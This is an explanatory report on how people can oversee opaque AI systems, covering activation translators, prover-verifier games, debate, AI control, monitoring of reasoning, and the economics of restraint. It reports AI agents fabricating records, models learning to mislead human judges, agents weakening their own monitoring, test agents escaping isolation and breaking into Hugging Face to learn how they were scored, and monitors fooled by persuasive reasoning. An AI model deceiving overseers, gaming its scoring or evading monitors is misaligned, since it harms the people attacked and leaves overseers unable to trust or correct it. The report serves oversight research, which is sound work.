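Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't need known answers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English. The reconstructor receives only the English and tries to rebuild the original activations.

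The training reduces the average squared difference between the original activations *h* and the rebuilt ones *ĥ*. To report how well this works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with always guessing the average activations *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 100 and the reconstruction an error of 30, the result would be 0.7. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text behind each activation, which brought the result to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Everything the reconstructor recovers about a particular activation must come from the English text, so the text carries a good deal of information.

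The method has helped Anthropic investigate its own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's translations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote a Russian word. The researchers then searched the training data and found the likely source, which was examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

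AI investigators with this tool were also better at finding the cause of the problem in the model trained to exploit 52 grader biases. They could succeed even without that model's training data.

A developer may not have to train a new translator for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translators trained on one model lose little accuracy on versions of that model that have had a little more training.

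### Whether a fluent translation is true

The training rewards text from which a computer can rebuild activations, but such text can still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations often contained invented details. If a passage mentioned a dynasty, the translation might name a king who did not appear in it. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the hospital needs to know whether the system is "deleting old backups" or "deleting old logs", and a translation could get that kind of detail wrong.

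*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this weakness. Researchers took translations of activations from 40 conversations and paired each with eight translations of other activations. A scoring model had to pick the translation that matched the activation, and it was right in all 320 comparisons. The researchers then paired each true translation with fluently rewritten versions in which one, two or four claims were false. The model picked the true translation only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A translation can therefore identify the activation it came from without accurately describing what that activation represents.

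A direct way to test a translation of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the translation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then wrote about a "ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, but editing a translation unrelated to the model's plan would have been unlikely to produce a mouse.

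Researchers can also test explanations using questions with known answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger and the period of an old book. The model usually did better when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the documents, so its activations evidently held information that it didn't use when reading the documents. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so translations of its activations would help it less on these questions.

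They also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. Sometimes it fabricated a record without disclosing this. Translations of its activations could include phrases such as "mock license records", which would be a useful warning for a hospital.

Bazzani and Mossing made the translations more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the translations became vague. The judge could only score claims it could verify from the text the model had read. If the translation said that the agent wanted to hide a mistake, the judge would have nothing to compare it with.

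With more training, every test score rose at first, but some, including the score for revealing how the model had solved a maths problem, later fell even as the reconstructions kept improving. A translator can earn a high reward by repeating the passage the model read, which helps rebuild the activations but gives an engineer no new information.

Translations have also failed to show what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several activation-based methods, including these translators, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If the hospital wants to know whether its agent would have deleted the backups on a half-empty disk, it should run the agent again on one.

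### Training a model to write checkable answers

Developers can train a model to give answers that a weaker reader can check, instead of translating its activations afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

Their game had two players, a strong model called the prover and a much smaller one called the verifier. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it got better at spotting tricks, and repeated the process.

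For the train problem, a sneaky prover might write that 19 people got off and "twice as many, 38, were then aboard". A verifier that checked only for tidy arithmetic would accept this. After training on enough such solutions, it would reject them, and the helpful prover would have to make clear what each number stood for.

The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. By contrast, when OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as before the training.

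However, training for checkable solutions raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers did. A hospital might accept the smaller gain for an agent with access to its backups, but a company selling a maths model might not. The sneaky prover also got better at fooling people as training went on, so the game produces a model skilled at deception as well as one that explains clearly, and somebody has to keep the deceptive model out of use.

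The researchers also needed an answer key to label wrong solutions for the verifier. School maths problems have one, but the engineers planning the sea wall don't, and neither does anyone who wants to know whether a model's account of its own motives is true.

### Letting two models argue

If nobody knows the correct answer to a question, a second AI system might be able to point out mistakes in the first one's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, a person or a weaker model judges, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

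A longer version of the train problem shows how debate could save the judge work. Suppose the train makes 1,024 stops and two models give different final passenger counts, 67 and 71. The judge can't check every stop, but can ask both models how many people were aboard after stop 512. If they agree, the mistake comes later; if not, it comes earlier. Ten questions like this narrow the dispute to a single stop, where the models agree on the number before it but not after. The judge checks that stop and knows that at least one model is wrong. If one has been honest throughout, the judge knows which one is wrong.

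Many real arguments don't divide so neatly. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the faulty step. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, under certain mathematical assumptions.

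Experiments with judges have been encouraging for problems where the AI systems have information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two AI debaters had read the story and could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

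Rahman and colleagues tested people on disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Hearing two AI advisers argue made them about 10% more accurate than hearing one.

The debaters' main advantage in these experiments was that they had the story and the judge did not. A judge with the story and enough time could have found the answer alone. A hospital that cannot follow its agent's reasoning already has all the activations and would still not understand them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to that situation by including tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information. On those tasks, debate was sometimes no better than letting the weaker model that served as judge answer by itself. Debate did help the weaker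 models when they lacked a text that the debaters could see.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

People could also learn from an AI system until they no longer need a simpler explanation. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

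They represented an idea as a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer. The weights had to give a higher total for the positions in a line of play that AlphaZero preferred than for those in a line it rejected:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small makes most of the weights zero, which keeps the idea simple.

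The researchers then discarded most of the ideas they found. They taught each idea to another AI player by showing it example positions, and kept the idea only if that player improved at related positions. They also removed ideas that fitted the patterns in human games at least as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with the moves it had calculated but no explanation in words. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The puzzle counts below follow from the published percentages.

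| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24. That is a large gain for people who were already among the best players in the world, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

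The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood at least some of the ideas. In one position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players usually avoid because it exposes the king. One grandmaster explained which squares AlphaZero's preparatory move protected and called the pawn advance "not natural".

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the study, accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, according to 72news.ru. A scientist who could use an AI system's method to solve problems, but couldn't explain the method to colleagues, would probably not be satisfied.

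Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. The rules are fixed, a strong program can evaluate almost any move in seconds, and the grandmasters had already spent much of their lives studying the game. No one has comparable experience with how a hospital agent manages its disks. Even if someone did, the study taught grandmasters to recognise good moves from AlphaZero, which had no reason to hide anything, whereas the hospital needs to recognise dangerous actions that its agent might be hiding.

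### Who explains the explainer

One objection to all these methods is that the explainer is usually a large neural network too. If the hospital can't trust its agent because nobody understands it, it has no better reason to trust an oracle that nobody understands. A third system could explain the oracle, but the same objection would apply to that system.

Hospitals face a similar problem with interpreters. A manager who speaks no Portuguese can't follow what an interpreter says to a patient, but can test the interpreter on recorded conversations that somebody else has already translated. The secret-word models test oracles in the same way. They are good for exposing an incompetent explainer, and a 21% success rate is a clear warning, but they are less good for exposing one that is accurate except in the cases that matter.

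*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that further training left with blind spots for particular concepts, so they can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. An oracle with a blind spot for deletion might still pass every test about secret words.

Another reply is to use an explainer too weak to deceive anyone. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, uses a trusted weaker model to check the work of an untrusted stronger one. Developers can be fairly confident that a weak model isn't carrying out a secret plan, because it fails at much simpler plans. The verifier in OpenAI's maths game was also a weak model. But unless developers can trust newer checkers as well, the gap between the checker and the model it checks grows with every generation, and a checker that is far behind may accept bad work because it doesn't understand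 it.

The hospital could also ask for an explainer that doesn't share the agent's faults. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle from the original version of a model and then used it on versions with planted secrets, so the oracle had not been through the training that planted them. This protects against faults introduced by later training, but not against faults already in the original.

A model from another company would be more independent, but it may be a worse explainer. Karvonen and colleagues cite research showing that models explain their own internal computations better than other models do. Unless the hospital can afford both explainers, it has to choose between one that may explain the agent better and one that is less likely to share the agent's faults. With both, it can compare their answers and investigate where they differ.

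Given the evidence above, I would argue that the best reply is that the explanation should predict something people can check for themselves, because this relies least on the explainer being trustworthy.

For example, the translator suggested a cause for the Russian replies. If it was right, the training data would contain a certain kind of mistake, and researchers looked and found it. They didn't have to trust the translator, just as mathematicians don't have to trust Claude when Lean has checked its proof. The chain of explainers can stop at any point where people can do the last check themselves.

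Engineers can test an explainer's claims about another AI system only if those claims imply something observable. It is easy to test the claim that an agent deletes backups when the disk is more than 95% full, but hard to test the claim that it will betray a hospital once it has enough access until it's too late. Even if the explainer is right about everything the engineers test, it could be wrong about the rest.

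The circularity problem also arises in practice, because AI agents increasingly build and maintain the systems that monitor them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reported in October 2026 that agents at OpenAI had weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary engineering work.

### When an explanation persuades the monitor

An explanation can fail even if nobody tampers with the monitoring, because a persuasive explanation may be false. Wen and colleagues showed this with human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with rewards based on human approval, without asking them to mislead anyone. On questions about long passages, the training made people more likely to approve of the answers without making the answers more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points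 more often.

An AI monitor may miss more violations when it can read another model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor the older GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. When the monitor saw only a record of the older model's actions, it missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also saw the full chain of thought, it missed 51%, according to Exame.

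The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. The hospital's monitor might raise an alarm if it sees only a command that deletes a folder of backups, but it might not if it first reads three careful paragraphs about why the folder is redundant. The extra text might also have distracted the monitor by making the record much longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't explain the cause.

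Exame reports that the card also omits the number of records. Missing 7 violations out of 37 and then 19 out of 37 would produce the same two percentages as missing 190 and then 510 out of 1,000, but the larger sample would be much stronger evidence. The test also took place in a simulation, with no real systems at risk.

The monitor came from the same family as the model it was checking, and AISI warns that such models may share blind spots. AISI could not easily test whether another company's model would have done better, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said this request made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

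The result conflicts with most of OpenAI's earlier tests, in which monitors usually did best when they saw both actions and reasoning. One comparison is too little evidence to conclude that monitors should ignore the chain of thought. A hospital could run its monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, and fewer if the run with reasoning caught any that the other run missed. It would also have raised at least as many false alarms as either run alone, but the published figures don't show how many.

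## What holding systems back costs, compared with overseeing them

A hospital whose monitor misses some of its AI agent's violations could switch the agent off, or keep using it but remove its access to the backups. The agent's developer could also withhold it from customers, or stop work on a more capable version. These options prevent different harms and have different drawbacks.

### Five degrees of restraint

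| Restraint | What it prevents | What it leaves untouched | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a running system | Further harm from that system | Copies running elsewhere | Restart it |
| Withholding release | Harm from customers' use | The developer's own use, and rival systems | Release it later |
| Limiting uses | Harm in the forbidden jobs | Harm in the permitted jobs, and open weights that others have copied | Lift the limits one by one |
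| Stopping further training | The dangers of a more capable successor | Models already in use, and rivals' training | Resume from the saved weights |
| Forgoing an architecture | Reasoning that the design would hide | Misleading text from ordinary models, and rivals who use the design | Adopt the design later |

An agent that has been shut off can be running again in minutes, but the shutdown itself may do harm. A hospital that relies on an agent to maintain its servers may hesitate to shut it off if no one on staff can still do that work by hand.

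Withholding a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it. IAPS, a think tank, points out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the most advanced systems stay inside companies for months before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, as O'Keefe and Winter note, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. A developer that keeps the weights private this year can still publish them next year, but once it has published them, it can't delete copies from other people's computers or control what those people do with them. Any restraint on an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication.

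The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use (state hazard) from the danger of building a stronger one (step hazard). Pausing training removes the step hazard while the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues. If existing models carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month and all training stopped for a year, the risk over that year would still be about 11%.

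The earliest way to hold a system back is to decide against using its architecture. According to Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), a developer loses less by dropping an opaque design while it is still a small prototype. But researchers have already published several of these designs, so other developers can still use them if one developer decides not to.

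### A simple rule for deciding

Whether to use an opaque system depends on four quantities. *B* is the benefit of using it, *p* is the chance that it has a serious hidden fault, *L* is the loss that such a fault would cause if nobody intervened, and *d* is the share of that loss that oversight prevents. A simple rule is to use the system if:

*B* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

The right side is the expected loss that the overseers fail to prevent. As an invented example, suppose the hospital's agent brings a benefit of 100, has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, and could cause a loss of 50,000, with benefit and loss measured in, say, thousands of pounds.

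| Share of harm that oversight prevents | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | Use the agent |
| 80% | 100 | Break-even |
| 50% | 250 | Don't use it |
| 0% | 500 | Don't use it |

People who disagree about whether to shut off opaque systems may therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about how well monitoring works. Under the same rule, a monitor could be good enough for one job and not for another. If the worst possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50,000, the hospital could use the agent without oversight.

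### What the hospital doesn't know

The hospital has no reliable figure for *p*. If the chance of a hidden fault were 0.1%, the expected loss without oversight would be only 50. If it were 10%, oversight would have to prevent 98% of the harm to make the agent worth using. The hospital can't use clean test results to tell which figure is closer to the truth if the agent recognises when it is being tested.

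Estimates of *d* are not much better. The monitor in the British experiment caught 81% of violations without the reasoning and 49% with it. If those were the shares of harm prevented, the expected losses would be 95 and 255, so the hospital would use the agent if the monitor worked without the reasoning and reject it otherwise. But catching a violation does not always prevent the harm, since an alert may arrive after the backups are gone.

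The share of harm prevented can also be much lower than the share of faults caught. Suppose nine out of ten faulty agents are clumsy and the monitor stops all of them, but the tenth hides its intentions and the monitor never stops it. The monitor catches 90% of faults. But if the hidden agent does ten times as much damage as a clumsy one, the monitor prevents only 9/19 of the harm, or about 47%. Hidden agents could plausibly do more damage, because the ability to conceal a plan may also help an agent carry out a more harmful one.

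*d* can also change between versions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI had predicted such a decline a few weeks earlier. A hospital that approved its agent when oversight prevented 90% of the harm would have to recalculate for the next version. If oversight prevented only 75%, the expected loss would be 125 and the agent would no longer be worth using.

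### Losses that do not average out

An expected loss of 50 counts a small chance of ruin the same as a certain loss of 50. That is reasonable for a large insurer with many unrelated risks. If 1,000 hospitals ran 1,000 unrelated agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault, about ten hospitals would have a faulty agent and the others could help pay for the damage. If they all ran copies of one agent, there would be a 99% chance that none had the fault and a 1% chance that all of them did. The expected loss is the same, but no insurer could easily pay for a thousand failures at once.

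The problem is worse if the loss is permanent. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 90%, each new system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the full loss. If people used 1,000 such systems with unrelated faults, the chance of at least one full loss would be about 63%. A society can accept that risk if the loss is money, because the benefits of the other systems will cover it, but not if the loss is human control over AI, because there may be no later benefits to offset it.

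The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. O'Keefe and Winter list incidents from 2026 whose victims had not chosen to take any risk. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

A developer may therefore find it profitable to use a system that does more harm than good. With *d* at 50%, the agent brings society a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 250. If the developer collects 60 of the benefit and pays for a tenth of the loss, it can expect to gain 35. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the whole loss, but only up to the point of bankruptcy.

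Even a developer that would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else may accept too much risk. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. But it finds that even greater risks would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival, because a good outcome might greatly extend their lives and they give no weight to the generations who would never exist after a bad one.

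### The value of waiting

Supporters of precaution think the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use a system that might cause permanent harm. On this view, the hospital should keep the agent off until somebody produces good evidence, rather than go ahead because its guesses for *p* and *d* look favorable.

Waiting can be the better choice even when the simple rule favours using the agent now. Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that oversight prevents 90% of the harm and a 20% chance that it prevents only 50%. The expected loss is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 250 = 90. The benefit is 100, so the hospital gains 10 on average by using the agent now.

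Now suppose that a year of research would show which figure is right, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 80. The hospital would use the agent only if the news was good, in which case it would gain 80 − 50 = 30. The chance of good news is 80%, so waiting is worth 24 on average, more than twice as much as going ahead now.

If the engineers learned nothing during the year, the benefit would be 80 and the expected loss still 90, so the agent would no longer be worth using. The case for waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. A developer that stops training and uses the spare computing power to serve more customers learns much less about safety than one that gives it to safety researchers.

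Gan works through a scenario in which one developer goes from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. Based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this transition would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

To keep the danger below a limit close to 1% a month, safety research would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power, so the research would take about 17 months. The developer can take at most 30 months over the whole transition, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The developer can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

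One of Gan's plans puts all the computing power into safety research first and then follows the original development schedule. The delay sets the developer back less than one might expect, because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use most of the rest for more safety research.

This plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% if research is just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits. Customers lose all service for the first two years, but only 13% of the service's value over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the plan reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%.

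Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. The scenario is therefore more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know than for predicting what a pause would achieve.

### The cost of delay

Delaying more capable AI could also mean more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a much more capable AI might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may be wise to wait for a better surgeon but could die first.

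Bostrom starts with a deliberately simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Launching such a system immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, increases average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the hoped-for medical progress. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

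Average life expectancy is also a strange guide to this decision. At a risk of 96%, the average would rise from 40 years to 56, although everyone would almost certainly die. Bostrom does not claim that such a high risk is acceptable, and he goes on to build models in which safety improves over time. In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. The case for launching early is stronger when safety improves very quickly, because the system is soon safe, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

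In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favors having developers build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which means withholding release rather than stopping training. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

These models count only people already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that for someone who also cares about future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the new paper as mostly an argument for rushing. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI might kill him before he is 65, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

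The argument that holding systems back loses lives applies only to systems that would save them. Keeping an opaque model out of drug research might delay a cure, but keeping one out of parole decisions would not. Delay can also limit what people learn. If the physicist Mario Krenn had thrown out every computer-designed experiment that made no sense to him at first, laboratories might never have tried some of them. Developers would also know less about how agents fail if agents had been kept out of real use, because some of OpenAI's safety tests came from incidents there.

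### The monitorability tax

A developer may be able to pay for better oversight instead of withholding a system. OpenAI tested one way of doing this in 2025. It trained a family of models whose initial training varied a hundredfold in computing power, then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared how well models with equal performance could be monitored.

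A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A smaller model does less computation per token, so it can do less of its reasoning in its activations and has to write more of it down.

OpenAI calls the downside of this swap a "monitorability tax", which includes the extra computing power for the longer reasoning and any small loss of ability that remains. OpenAI summarises the trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability."

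Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large model uses 10 units of computing power per token and answers in 1,000 tokens, while a smaller one uses 2 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The large model uses 10,000 units per answer and the smaller one uses 16,000, so the tax is 60%.

Accepting the tax could make the hospital's agent worth using. If the swap raised the share of harm prevented from 50% to 90%, the expected loss would fall from 250 to 50. The agent's benefit is 100, so using it would be worthwhile with any tax below 50.

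OpenAI trained each model only once, and a mid-sized one did not fit the pattern, perhaps by chance. The tests of ability resembled the training tasks, so the trade might be worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also ignored the time that longer reasoning takes, which matters if a server is failing while the agent reasons. Swapping in a smaller model works only when the large model would otherwise run with little reasoning, because no smaller model can replace the best available one on a job that needs it at full effort.

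Other ways of keeping models legible also have drawbacks. A developer that forgoes latent reasoning, for example, gives up any efficiency it would have brought. Nobody knows how large that loss will be for future models, and its size largely determines whether developers will accept it voluntarily.

### Why each developer may give up legibility

Competition can make developers abandon reasoning that humans can read, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem. A developer may fear that a rival will offer the same performance more cheaply by using a model that does not reason in human language.

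Two hypothetical companies, Ash and Birch, can each keep their models legible or switch to a cheaper opaque design. The numbers, again invented, show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | Birch keeps legibility | Birch abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash keeps legibility** | Ash 3, Birch 3 | Ash 1, Birch 4 |
| **Ash abandons it** | Ash 4, Birch 1 | Ash 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch keeps its models legible, Ash gets 4 by abandoning legibility and 3 by keeping it. If Birch abandons legibility, Ash gets 2 by abandoning it too and 1 by keeping it. Ash therefore does better by abandoning legibility whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. Both end up with 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept their models legible.

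A promise does not solve this problem if neither company can check what the other is doing. Customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, so Birch could switch to an opaque design for its internal models and Ash might not find out for months.

Suppose instead that an inspector might catch a company that breaks the agreement, and that being caught costs the company 2, through a fine or lost contracts. A company gains 1 by abandoning legibility, whatever its rival does. If the chance of being caught is above 50%, the expected penalty is more than 1, and both companies do better by keeping their models legible. With a smaller monitorability tax, a lower chance of being caught is enough. If the opaque design gained a company only 0.2, a 10% chance would cancel that gain.

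Fear of catastrophe could change the payoffs even without an inspector. If Ash believed its own opaque models might ruin it too, its payoff for abandoning legibility while Birch kept its models legible might fall from 4 to 2. Ash would then prefer to keep its models legible, provided it trusted Birch to do the same.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result for two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. If losing control would do enough harm, each country does better by pausing as long as the other pauses too. If the harm seems smaller, the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first outweighs the fear of losing control, and a country that is behind may race because it sees a chance to overtake.

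### What an inspector could check

Redwood Research proposes that companies publish independently checked figures for the opaque serial depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes. The requirement would cover any general-purpose model at least as good as the best public one from six months earlier. Inspectors could check the figures without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures. A company could reveal less about its technology by stating a model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's.

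Redwood also wants outside experts to test whether they can train a model to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning, because depth does not measure everything that matters. If they succeed easily, the AI company can't claim that its monitors would catch a model that learned to hide its misbehavior by itself.

Companies do not yet disclose enough for such comparisons. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors catch misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps those monitors. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four.

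A badly chosen measure could also reward the wrong company. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki would base his proposed limits on AI development partly on perplexity. He expects further major abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. But companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token.

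Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 100. A company that splits the passage into 125 tokens gets a score of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 160 gets about 0.63, so its model seems to have passed the limit already. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. But companies also train on different material, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

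### Whether restraint hands the lead to others

Without verification, a careful developer may decide it has to keep up. If it stops, customers and researchers may move to less careful rivals, and the most capable systems will then belong to people who monitor them less. Schmidt rejects a general slowdown partly because of global competition. Steven Koonin, a physicist, adds that AI is harder to verify than earlier technologies with military uses, and that countries will comply only when it suits them. He also expects AI's benefits to make long restraint unpopular. He would rather shape its development than try to prevent it, and wants whoever leads to be reasonably open and accountable.

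Critics answer that every developer can make this argument, including the careless ones. If each considers itself the responsible one, they will all keep building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who fear catastrophe and race anyway as "stuck in a collective action problem", and proposes an agreement between governments to get them out of it.

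A lead also makes people safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A careful developer with that lead could slow down to do safety research and still be in front. If it never slowed down, it would have no more time to examine its models than a careless developer would.

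Leading companies also influence what others build. If a well-known company shows that an opaque design works, its rivals have a reason to copy it. If the company decides not to build it, rivals may still discover the design, but they would have to take the risk of developing it themselves.

The competition argument is much stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. A hospital that stops its agent from deleting backups gives no advantage to a rival AI company, and neither does a court that replaces a secret score with a short list of rules. A developer that stopped all training could lose its lead within a year. Giving up an opaque architecture falls somewhere in between, depending on how much cheaper or more capable the opaque models turn out to be.

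## Where developers and governments have drawn the line

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and added more monitoring. Later that month it held back the next version, but only because that version misbehaved in tests. Researchers and legislators have proposed rules that would partly take such decisions away from developers, and a few of these proposals come close to Schmidt's.

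### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took four more days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

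This is fairly close to Schmidt's scenario of agents working together unobserved, except that these agents left a record people could read. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. The company's later replay of the incident supports this, though by then the company had the benefit of hindsight.

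People could have followed the agents' reasoning, but nobody was reading it. A rule to shut off systems whose reasoning people cannot follow would therefore have left these agents running. Requiring a working monitor for every agent while it runs would have done more good. OpenAI now says it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their reasoning.

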